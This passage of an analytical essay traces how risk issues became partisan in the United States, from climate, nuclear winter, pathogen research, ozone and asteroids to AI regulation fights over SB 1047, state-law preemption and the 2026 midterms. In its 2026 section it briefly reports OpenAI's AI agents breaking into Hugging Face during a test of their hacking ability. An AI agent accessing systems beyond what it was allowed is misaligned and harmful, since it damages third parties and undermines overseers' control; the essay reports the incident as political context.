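Solution aversion also fits the history. In 1988, according to Grist, bills to limit emissions had many cosponsors and George H. W. Bush's administration was eager to work with Democrats on energy. Voters began to divide around the time of the Kyoto Protocol, when action came to mean a treaty with binding limits. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay by an AI safety advocate, similarly argues that the remedies threatened powerful industries and resembled what the left already wanted, and that activists made things worse by also campaigning on other causes.

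Americans on the right have also lost trust in science more broadly. According to the review *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity*, they trusted science the most of any political group in the early 1970s and the least by the 2000s. However, the review adds that conservatives trust science that helps industry make things more than science that studies the harm industry does. Most research on existential risk from technology is of the second kind.

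### Nuclear winter

Public discussion of nuclear winter was political from the start. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war would produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. Five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, then calculated how much the Earth would cool by estimating how much would burn in different wars, how much soot the fires would lift into the atmosphere and how much sunlight the soot would absorb. They found that temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25°C after a war of several thousand megatons, and that even 100 megatons could have severe effects if the bombs fell on cities.

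The group calculated these temperatures with a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. The model had no winds to spread the smoke unevenly, no seasons and no oceans to keep the coasts warm. The group acknowledged limits like these.

Sagan announced the result on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came free with Sunday newspapers and reached millions of homes. A public conference in Washington followed the next day. The paper did not appear in *Science* until 23 December, so for nearly eight weeks other scientists had no published calculations to check.

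Sagan chose this order because he did not consider the work unchecked, as a large group of scientists had already gone through a draft at a closed meeting in April. He also believed the public should hear about a danger of this size while governments were still making decisions that affected it. Reagan had announced his missile defence plan in March 1983, American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and a mass movement was calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons.

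Sagan was a well-known critic of Reagan's arms policy. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, he argued that a war might trigger the catastrophe once it involved roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, and that the superpowers, which had tens of thousands between them, should cut their arsenals below that level. Anyone who supported Reagan's build-up now had reason to hope the science was wrong. Conservative magazines attacked the research as propaganda, and the physicist Edward Teller, who had championed missile defence, argued that the effects were far too uncertain to support such claims.

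Reagan's Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible and that this strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Reagan told an interviewer that year that a nuclear war might have no winner, and cited 19th-century volcanic eruptions that had brought snow in July. So the main quarrel was between hawks and doves over what to do, and it matched the party divide only roughly. Nuclear winter has no long series of polls, as climate change does, to show whether ordinary Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the science.

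The first major scientific correction came in 1986 from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had no obvious wish to help the hawks. Schneider later became one of the best-known scientists warning about global warming. Their three-dimensional model, which included winds, seasons and some effect from the oceans, showed much milder cooling, more like autumn than winter, though still enough to threaten harvests across the world. Sagan's reputation suffered again in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, and he later listed the warning among his mistakes.

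Interest in nuclear winter faded when the Cold War ended. From 2007 Alan Robock, Brian Toon (one of the original five) and others used modern climate models to study a war between India and Pakistan. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, calculated that far less soot than they had assumed would reach the upper atmosphere, where it can stay for years. In 2022 a team including Robock and Toon estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. The groups disagree mainly about how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, which were also key uncertainties in 1983.

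It is hard to say how much harm Sagan's approach did. He made nuclear winter famous, which a paper in *Science* alone would not have done. But he also tied the estimate to an arms policy, so when the estimate came down, his opponents could claim that his aim had always been to promote that policy.

### Experiments on dangerous pathogens

In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the way people do. Supporters said such work would help doctors recognise dangerous strains early, while critics said an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research, though the term also covers a lot of harmless biology.

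For almost ten years, scientists argued about experiments that might make viruses more dangerous, and party politics had little to do with it. In October 2014, Barack Obama's administration paused new funding for such experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. Donald Trump's first administration lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of individual projects instead. A voter judging by these decisions would have guessed that Democrats were the more cautious party.

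COVID-19 reversed this. Early in 2020 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, suggested that the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Trump soon took up the idea. In February a group of scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, ran a group that had passed American government money to the Wuhan laboratory. Many journalists and Democrats dismissed the laboratory theory, partly because of who was promoting it. Others thought the theory helped Trump avoid blame for his handling of the pandemic.

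In May 2021 a group of prominent scientists called for a proper investigation into the origin of the virus, and Joe Biden ordered an intelligence review. American intelligence agencies have still not agreed on an answer, and most of those that lean one way have low confidence in their conclusion. By the time of the review, though, people already associated the question with Anthony Fauci, the government's leading expert on infectious disease. Republicans accused him of funding research that caused the pandemic, and Democrats defended him. Even so, many ordinary Democrats suspected a laboratory origin. In a YouGov poll in March 2023, just over half of Democrats and about 85% of Republicans thought the virus had probably come from a laboratory.

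Republicans then became the main advocates of restrictions. In 2023, Florida banned research that makes potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. Senator Rand Paul proposed an independent board that could block federal funding for risky research. The Biden administration issued its own stricter rules in 2024, but they got much less attention.

On 5 May 2025, the day before Biden's rules were due to take effect, Trump signed an order to replace them. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and paused such work in the United States until a new policy was ready. Scientists who broke the order's rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The National Institutes of Health then halted dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and many researchers complained that they could not tell what counted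 as dangerous. The White House missed its 120-day deadline for the new policy and still had not issued it at the start of 2026.

People who had wanted such limits since 2011 now had a president who agreed with them, but in August 2025 his health department cancelled 22 vaccine projects based on mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID vaccines. Someone worried about engineered pandemics would probably want both tighter control of experiments and faster vaccines, and in 2025 neither party offered quite that combination.

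A closely related safeguard, screening orders for synthetic DNA, has stayed largely outside the dispute. Companies that sell the DNA can check whether an order contains part of a dangerous pathogen. This screening has little to do with who was responsible for COVID-19, and both Biden and Trump issued executive orders on it. In early 2026, Cotton joined Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, in proposing a bill to make it compulsory.

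### Ozone and asteroids

The treaty to protect the ozone layer is the usual counterexample. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Manufacturers fought further limits, and Reagan's first appointees showed little interest in them. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later Reagan's government helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. The Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

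Not everyone in Reagan's cabinet supported the ozone treaty. His interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. But government economists found that preventing skin cancer was worth far more than the treaty would cost. Also, only a handful of companies made the ozone-depleting gases. The largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Because DuPont expected to sell the replacements, a global limit threatened it less than a ban in America alone.

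The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compared official and academic estimates of the costs and benefits of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. On the figures he used, Montreal would cost the United States about $21 billion, while Kyoto would cost about $325 billion and bring Americans far smaller benefits. Such estimates are open to argument, especially for a problem as long-lasting as climate change, but they help explain why the United States accepted Montreal and rejected Kyoto.

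Agreement on ozone was not permanent either. In 1995 some House Republicans held hearings to challenge the science and tried to delay or repeal the ban on CFCs. They failed, and by then many companies had switched to substitutes and had no reason to want the ban lifted.

Asteroid defence, by contrast, has had support from presidents and congresses of both parties, and no industry loses money when an asteroid is found. In 1998 NASA agreed with Congress to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and in 2005 Congress extended the goal to those wider than 140 metres, with a deadline of 2020. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The mission cost roughly $325 million.

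Asteroid defence raised a political question, but the debate stayed among specialists and politicians never had to choose a side. In the 1990s Teller and other weapons scientists wanted to prepare nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids, while Sagan warned that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Bipartisan support has not produced much urgency, since NASA had found fewer than half of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across when the 2020 deadline passed.

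### What set the cases apart

| Case | Cost of acting | Who stood to lose | Who raised it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Very high | Fossil fuel companies and many of their customers | Scientists |
| Nuclear winter | Large cuts in weapons | Supporters of Reagan's build-up | Scientists, including a known critic of Reagan |
| Pathogen experiments | Low | Some virologists and their funders | Scientists |
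| Ozone | Moderate | A few chemical companies | Scientists |
| Asteroids | Low | Almost nobody | Scientists |

Cost explains some of this. Climate change had the most expensive remedy and produced the deepest division, while the two cases with little division were fairly cheap to deal with. Substitutes lower the cost, because a company that can sell the replacement has less to lose from a ban.

Pathogen research does not fit this pattern, however. Limits on a small number of experiments would affect few voters or businesses, yet the parties took sides. The change came in 2020, when people began arguing about who was to blame for a disaster that killed more than a million Americans. Republicans could also support limits without giving up their usual dislike of government, because the main remedy was to end government funding for the experiments, which fits solution aversion quite well.

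Who spoke first mattered less, since having a scientist do so gave no lasting protection against partisanship. Scientists raised the alarm in all five cases. Four of these became public disputes, and in three of the four the scientists were not strongly identified with a party at the time. Climate change and pathogen research both went for years without clearly dividing voters by party, and then politicians became the most visible speakers on both.

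The contrast between ozone and climate change is also less convincing because the cases come from different periods. Democrats and Republicans overlapped much more in 1987 than ten or twenty years later, and Guber's figures show that they also came to divide over air pollution and rainforests. Ozone might have divided the parties too if scientists had discovered the hole in 2005.

A partial test came in 2022, when the Senate approved an amendment to the Montreal Protocol limiting hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but strongly warm the planet. Although this was climate policy at a time of intense polarisation, it passed 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American manufacturers had already developed alternatives and lobbied for the amendment. More Republicans still voted against it than for it, so industry support reduced the partisan divide but did not eliminate it.

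Five cases cannot establish a general rule. They differ in so many ways that several explanations fit equally well, and people tend to choose cases they remember because of how they turned out. Nor is a policy's cost an entirely independent cause, since opponents have an incentive to exaggerate it. A few cases can still rule out simple claims. Reagan's treaty shows that a Republican government can accept strict environmental limits, and the pathogen dispute shows that a question can divide the parties even when acting on it would cost most people almost nothing.

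## How did work on AI law draw AI risk into party conflict?

Politicians became involved in AI risk because advocates and legislators proposed laws. Disputes over such laws tend to develop in this order:

1. A legislator proposes a law that would impose costs on particular companies.
2. The companies look for allies among politicians, trade groups and other firms.
3. Opponents question the motives and funders of the law's supporters, who often reply in kind.
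4. Party leaders, above all the president, take positions.
5. Other politicians line up with or against them.

By the end of 2026, companies and safety advocates had fought over several proposed laws, and Donald Trump had mostly sided with the companies. Politicians in each party had only partly united behind one side.

### What a president does to a question

Senators have a reason to support or oppose the president that has little to do with the issue itself. The political scientist Frances Lee described it in *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), a study of Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Voters see the president as the leader of his party, so his successes help senators from that party, while opposition senators gain little from them and may be hurt.

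Lee's strongest evidence comes from Senate votes on issues where liberals and conservatives had no clear positions. According to Mother Jones (2010), 39% of these issues ended in party-line votes, compared with 56% when the president had taken a position.

This doesn't prove that presidents cause the division, because they may choose issues that the parties were already about to fight over. Lee reduced this problem by controlling for the content of the issues, and in an appendix to her book *Beyond Ideology* she examined whether polarised issues are more likely to reach the president's agenda. Her data are more than 20 years old. But if the effect is real, a president can divide the parties over a subject on which they had no long-standing disagreement, such as AI until recently. Even so, 44% of the non-ideological issues that presidents took up did not end in a party-line vote.

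### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 set off a major dispute that did not divide the parties. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from his office, developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The American Prospect explained that the bill would have let the state sue a developer whose model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, if the developer had ignored its own safety plan or written one that fell short of industry best practice.

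The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund sponsored the bill with a youth group, Encode Justice, and a progressive group, Economic Security California Action. Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, gave the supporters' account, based partly on anonymous sources. It says the progressive group wanted a public computing cluster for academics and others, and that someone apparently made a deal to combine this with the safety rules, which put an unrelated progressive proposal in a bill about catastrophe.

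Neither side of the debate over California's AI safety bill belonged to one party. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) lists Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump for president that summer, among the supporters. Devon Mathis, a Republican in the state assembly, spoke in favour of the bill, and the Hollywood actors' union also supported it. Anthropic did not endorse it but said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The opponents included OpenAI, Meta and Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House.

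The bill's opponents in the technology industry hired lobbyists close to the governor, Gavin Newsom. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a friend of his, and the start-up investor Y Combinator hired someone with close ties to him, according to The American Prospect. Each side also had polls worded in its favor, and support for the bill ranged from 28% to 77% among them.

Eight Democratic members of Congress then asked Newsom to veto the bill. The American Prospect calculated that three of them had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. That figure included gifts from the companies' employees. But these three represent parts of Silicon Valley, so they would receive a lot of technology money and often hear technology companies' arguments even if the two were unrelated.

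Opponents also attacked the supporters' connections. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who ran Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's backers with "EA just doing EA things", referring to effective altruism. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company to help others comply with AI safety rules. Hendrycks gave up his stake, which the blog Astral Codex Ten valued at about $20 million. The blog in turn drew attention to Pelosi's investments and to an AI start-up founded by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose criticism of the bill Pelosi had cited.

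The assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, and Newsom vetoed it in September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out large models and ignored how people used them, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten questioned whether anyone sincerely held this view, since the bill's other critics had mostly worried about burdens on small developers.

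The most prominent politicians on both sides of the dispute were Democrats, though it otherwise had almost everything needed for a party fight. Republicans looking for a party cue would have found two Trump supporters on opposite sides, with Musk for the bill and Marc Andreessen against it. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who later worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, warned its supporters not to respond by allying with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He feared that AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause".

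### A well-funded lobby

The attack on funders had begun in Washington a year earlier. In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The nonprofit paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI and biosecurity in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. It had also given more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation that year and $97 million since 2019 to a technology think tank at Georgetown University. Experts from both had testified to Congress about catastrophic AI risks.

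Critics objected that Open Philanthropy, a donor with a position on AI law, was paying people who might help write it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy also had ties to AI companies. For instance, one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

Horizon replied that its fellowships did not promote particular policies, direct fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund similar fellowships. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor, promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Both sides agreed that Congress employed too few people who understood the technology.

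The critics were right that this was a well-funded lobby and that much expertise depended on one donor. The claim that applicants' beliefs did not matter is also slightly overstated. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. The article gives less evidence on whether the fellows changed any policy. Several senators' offices said that other staff supervised their fellows or that the fellows had little to do with AI.

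Horizon had placed its fellows with both parties, including the Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. But the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold Politico's story as one about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. The label had some basis, since Moskovitz has given heavily to Democrats, but Politico had focused mainly on links to AI companies. Common Dreams, a left-wing outlet, later published an opinion piece attacking the industry's super PAC over its "Trump-aligned" funders, so each outlet linked the money it wrote about to the opposing party.

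The industry has since built its own lobby. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces much of the industry's campaign to former employees of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Advocates can fairly say that others buy influence too, but that does not answer the objection about disclosure.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

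Many critics on the left worried less about who paid the fellows than about what Congress would neglect. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's proposed AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic claims "speculative science fiction". He also feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest, so time spent on extinction would leave less time for other issues.

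RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could study both kinds of danger at once. That is true, but the point was about Congress, and later events are better evidence against it. In the month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks. In 2025 Congress passed a law against sexual images made without consent, including AI fakes, but no law on catastrophic risk. Lawmakers have found it easier to act on harms that their voters already recognise.

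In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophic AI risk distracts the public from present harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments did not measure how legislative committees spend their time, but together with the record of laws, they suggest that the distraction has been small so far.

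Some critics on the left have also become friendlier to AI safety advocates. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* presented the SB 1047 fight as "capitalism versus humanity". Astral Codex Ten suggested that socialists had suspected the advocates of promoting the industry by exaggerating its power, and softened when they saw them oppose large technology companies. If so, the opposition that won the advocates trust on the left is also likely to make the Republicans closest to those companies trust them less.

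### The 99–1 vote

The companies responded to state laws mainly by asking Congress to preempt them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate. Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, and Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

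Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, Inside Privacy reported. Some Republican senators thought their states already had good AI laws and disliked the risk to federal internet grants, according to Axios (2025). One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, but then abandoned the deal. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate, including Cruz, agreed by 99 votes to 1.

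Such agreement was very unusual for that Congress. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that most Democrats opposed most Republicans in 85.3% of roll-call votes in 2025, the highest share in the history of its study. The previous record was 74.6%, in 2023.

However, the vote is weak evidence of senators' views on existential risk. The Markup (2025) reported that the Republican rebels talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Cantwell praised state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The margin probably also overstates how much senators agreed. A weaker moratorium had seemed possible shortly before the vote, and once the deal collapsed, few senators had anything to gain by defending the moratorium. Trump's advisers had argued for it more visibly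 than Trump himself, so Republicans could vote against it without openly defying him.

### Sacks, Anthropic and regulatory capture

Three months later Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, publicly attacked Anthropic after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quotes Clark describing the technology as "a real and mysterious creature". According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

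Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of one, gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. If every AI developer had to spend $5 million on tests and lawyers to get a licence, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a company with $10 million would spend half. Large companies might therefore welcome a rule that costs them money, because it would take a far larger share of their smaller competitors' revenue. Raji made the same argument from the left when she told Politico that licensing would entrench existing monopolies.

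Open Philanthropy answered that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would burden the richest companies, not start-ups. This argument works for a law like SB 1047, with its $100 million threshold, but is much weaker for a general licence. Even a law with a threshold might hurt start-ups indirectly, because many of them build on models that larger companies release for free, and those companies might stop releasing them if they became liable for the results.

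AI companies' record on regulation is too mixed to fit a simple account of regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had earlier asked Congress for a licensing system. Clark opposed licensing in 2023 because he thought it looked like "picking winners". It is harder to dismiss the narrower charge that SB 1047 would have favoured some companies over their rivals. Wiener's office said the bill would put into law commitments that the largest companies had already made voluntarily. A company that already kept them, as Anthropic says it does, would pay less to comply than a rival that had ignored them.

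Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were not faking their fears, and nothing in their record suggests otherwise. But people can sincerely believe in a danger and also profit from the rules against it, so legislators have to judge the rules on their merits. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation is weak. Other groups sponsored SB 1047, and Anthropic came to favor it only after it was amended. The 17 Republican governors also had their own reasons to defend their states' powers.

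Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, suggests that Sacks targeted safety advocates to avoid a fight inside his own party. Populist Republicans worried about jobs and children were more hostile to the technology, but attacking them would have started such a fight. Attacking safety advocates would not, because there were "no effective altruists in the GOP". This is conjecture about motives, but it would explain how a White House official can make a cause look like the other party's simply because nobody in his own party defends it.

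The defence of Anthropic also made the quarrel look more partisan. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, a technology investor and major Democratic donor, spoke up for the company. He did so even though Astral Codex Ten had counted him among the influential opponents of SB 1047. Amodei rejected the charge and tried to narrow the disagreement by aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance. Sacks, who had left his post by then, repeated the accusation on his podcast in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

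### The order against state laws

In December 2025 Trump took up preemption himself. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the commerce secretary to identify state laws that conflicted with national policy and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and financial pressure.

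The order also called for a draft federal law to override state rules. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the draft was to exempt state laws on child safety and on the states' own use of AI, along with most state rules on data centres. Child safety had been one of Blackburn's main reasons for opposing the moratorium, so that exemption looks like an attempt to win back Republicans who had rebelled in July.

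Lee's theory would predict Democrats moving away from preemption once Trump adopted it, and by late 2026 most of them had done so. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. But Democrats usually want more regulation of business than Republicans do, so they might have reached the same position without Trump. Republicans also did not unite behind him. One of them, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, objected to even a three-year limit on state laws.

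### Splits inside both parties

The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, divides each party's leading figures into an anti-AI and a pro-AI wing:

| | Anti-AI wing | Pro-AI wing |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and allies | Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren | Reid Hoffman, Ritchie Torres, Gavin Newsom |
| Republicans and allies | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn | JD Vance, David Sacks, Marc Andreessen |

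The two anti-AI wings attack the same companies in similar language, but they want different remedies. Even within the Democratic wing, Warren's allies want to break up or restrain monopolies, while Sanders talks mostly about workers losing their jobs. The pro-AI Republicans have been better organised than the pro-AI Democrats because they had access to the White House and shared many donors.

Saunders's map is less useful for sorting views on existential risk, because people can favour AI and still fear it. He puts Musk in the pro-AI Republican wing, although Musk endorsed SB 1047, and he counts Alex Bores, who wrote New York's safety law, as a pro-AI Democrat. Conversely, a senator who wants to protect truck drivers' jobs may have no interest in testing models for dangerous abilities. Advocates of safety laws therefore have potential supporters in all four groups but control none.

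Leicht thought influence within the Republican Party would shift from technology investors to populists as voters paid more attention to AI. The investors give the party money and expertise but bring few votes, so they have the most influence on subjects the public ignores. Populists represent large groups of voters and have more power in an election year. Leicht warned safety advocates against celebrating the shift, because he doubted that populists would make better AI policy.

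### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while the company was testing their hacking ability. Two months later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the head of Anthropic's alignment research agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

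Members of both parties responded within about a day. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused the companies of racing to build a "death machine". Sanders called senators to a briefing, and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch. In 2024 Lieu had said he would need to know the specific threat before he could support legislation. Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. Politicians could now cite an actual attack as well as forecasts, and many of them talked about extinction itself.

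Trump, by contrast, declared within a week of Coxon's resignation that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported separately. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It was voluntary and relied mostly on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord left open the possibility of later regulation, but Trump encouraged the industry to police itself.

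The alarm led to many bills but no safety law before the election. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (News From The States, 2026) reported that only one, a fairly weak measure on electricity costs, had a plausible chance of passing before November. Cruz and other Republicans could therefore call for guardrails without having to vote for any that Trump opposed.

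### After the midterms

The Democrats' victory gave them control, from January 2027, of the committees that investigate AI companies. Democratic senator Ed Markey joked that they would need to plant new forests to print all the subpoenas, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats have promised to look into AI safety and the White House's ties with the industry. Some of that scrutiny is overdue, but hearings on Trump's friends in the industry would give Republicans a reason to defend companies they might otherwise want to regulate.

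Republicans and Democrats both criticised the administration's handling of chip sales to China and pushed for stricter controls. In 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to give American buyers priority over buyers in China for advanced AI chips.

Democrats have not agreed on what such a law should say. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reporting. Others favour licences, new liability rules or federal charters like those banks hold. Democrats have also disagreed over whether to create a special committee on AI, which some incoming chairs oppose because it would take work away from their committees.

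Some safety proposals still have sponsors in both parties, including the kill-switch bill, according to National Law Review. Crowell & Moring also reports bipartisan support for requiring the leading developers to adopt formal risk-management plans, and some bipartisan support for banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. The Senate's lopsided votes on the moratorium and electricity costs do not show whether that support would last if Trump fought the proposals, since neither vote imposed safety rules on AI developers.

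A veto would provide that test. Even if every Democrat voted to override it, they would need 11 Republican senators and, on the latest count, about 31 House Republicans. Those Republicans would have to publicly defeat the leader of their own party, which is what they have most reason to avoid, according to Lee's theory.

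## What happened when AI risk became an election issue?

In 2022 effective altruists made their first big attempt to elect one of their own to Congress. Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer with an interest in AI and pandemics, ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Most of the money behind him came from Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Bankman-Fried said he believed in effective altruism, and WGLT (2022) reported that he felt drawn to "impressive people" working on AI and pandemic preparedness.

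Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Early returns in Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022) gave him 19% of the vote and her 41%.

Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent $11.4 million on Flynn, a record for one committee supporting a candidate in a House primary. Willamette Week reported that it also funded $846,000 of spending by Justice Unites Us, a super PAC that aims to support Asian Americans in politics, although Flynn is white. Disclosure rules let that group wait until after the primary to name its donor. House Majority PAC, a committee close to Nancy Pelosi, promised another $1 million, and six of Flynn's rivals condemned the promise in a joint statement, according to OPB (2022). Spending in support of Flynn totaled about $14 million, or more than $1,200 for each vote he won.

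Flynn's campaign said the money came from concern about pandemics. When a rival accused Flynn of illegally coordinating with Bankman-Fried, his spokesman said that the two had never met and that "we're talking about pandemic preparedness" (Michigan Public, 2022). Many people were still puzzled, and OPB ran a story titled *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* (2022). The source of the money became one of the main stories of the race.

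Flynn also had ordinary weaknesses as a candidate. Willamette Week found that he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he alienated environmentalists, an important group in a Democratic primary. Any candidate with these problems could have lost, so his defeat is weak evidence of whether voters care about existential risk.

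After Flynn's defeat, his sympathisers disagreed about what had gone wrong. Klee, a blogger who admires effective altruism, wrote that it had "spectacularly fumbled its first foray into electoral politics". Others replied that one defeat could not prove the donations a mistake, since even a small chance of electing a champion might be worth a lot. Greenough, a local Democratic organiser, told effective altruists that they had little idea how the campaign looked locally. She suggested getting to know the chairs of legislative committees and becoming a reliable source of information for them. Another forum user, alexrichard, pointed out that Flynn's supporters had treated the general election as almost won, yet Salinas led by only 2.4 points while votes were being counted that November. A primary victory would therefore have been worth less than they had assumed.

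### Two networks

Leading the Future, which wants light federal AI rules that override state laws, launched in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had built. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races, including $40 million to help unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of cryptocurrency. Fairshake spends heavily to punish a few opponents and gives smaller sums to likely allies in both parties. The two groups shared a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and two of their largest donors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC* (2026).

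Public First, which wants stricter rules, launched a few months later. The two networks have a similar structure, as HR NEWS (2026) describes:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
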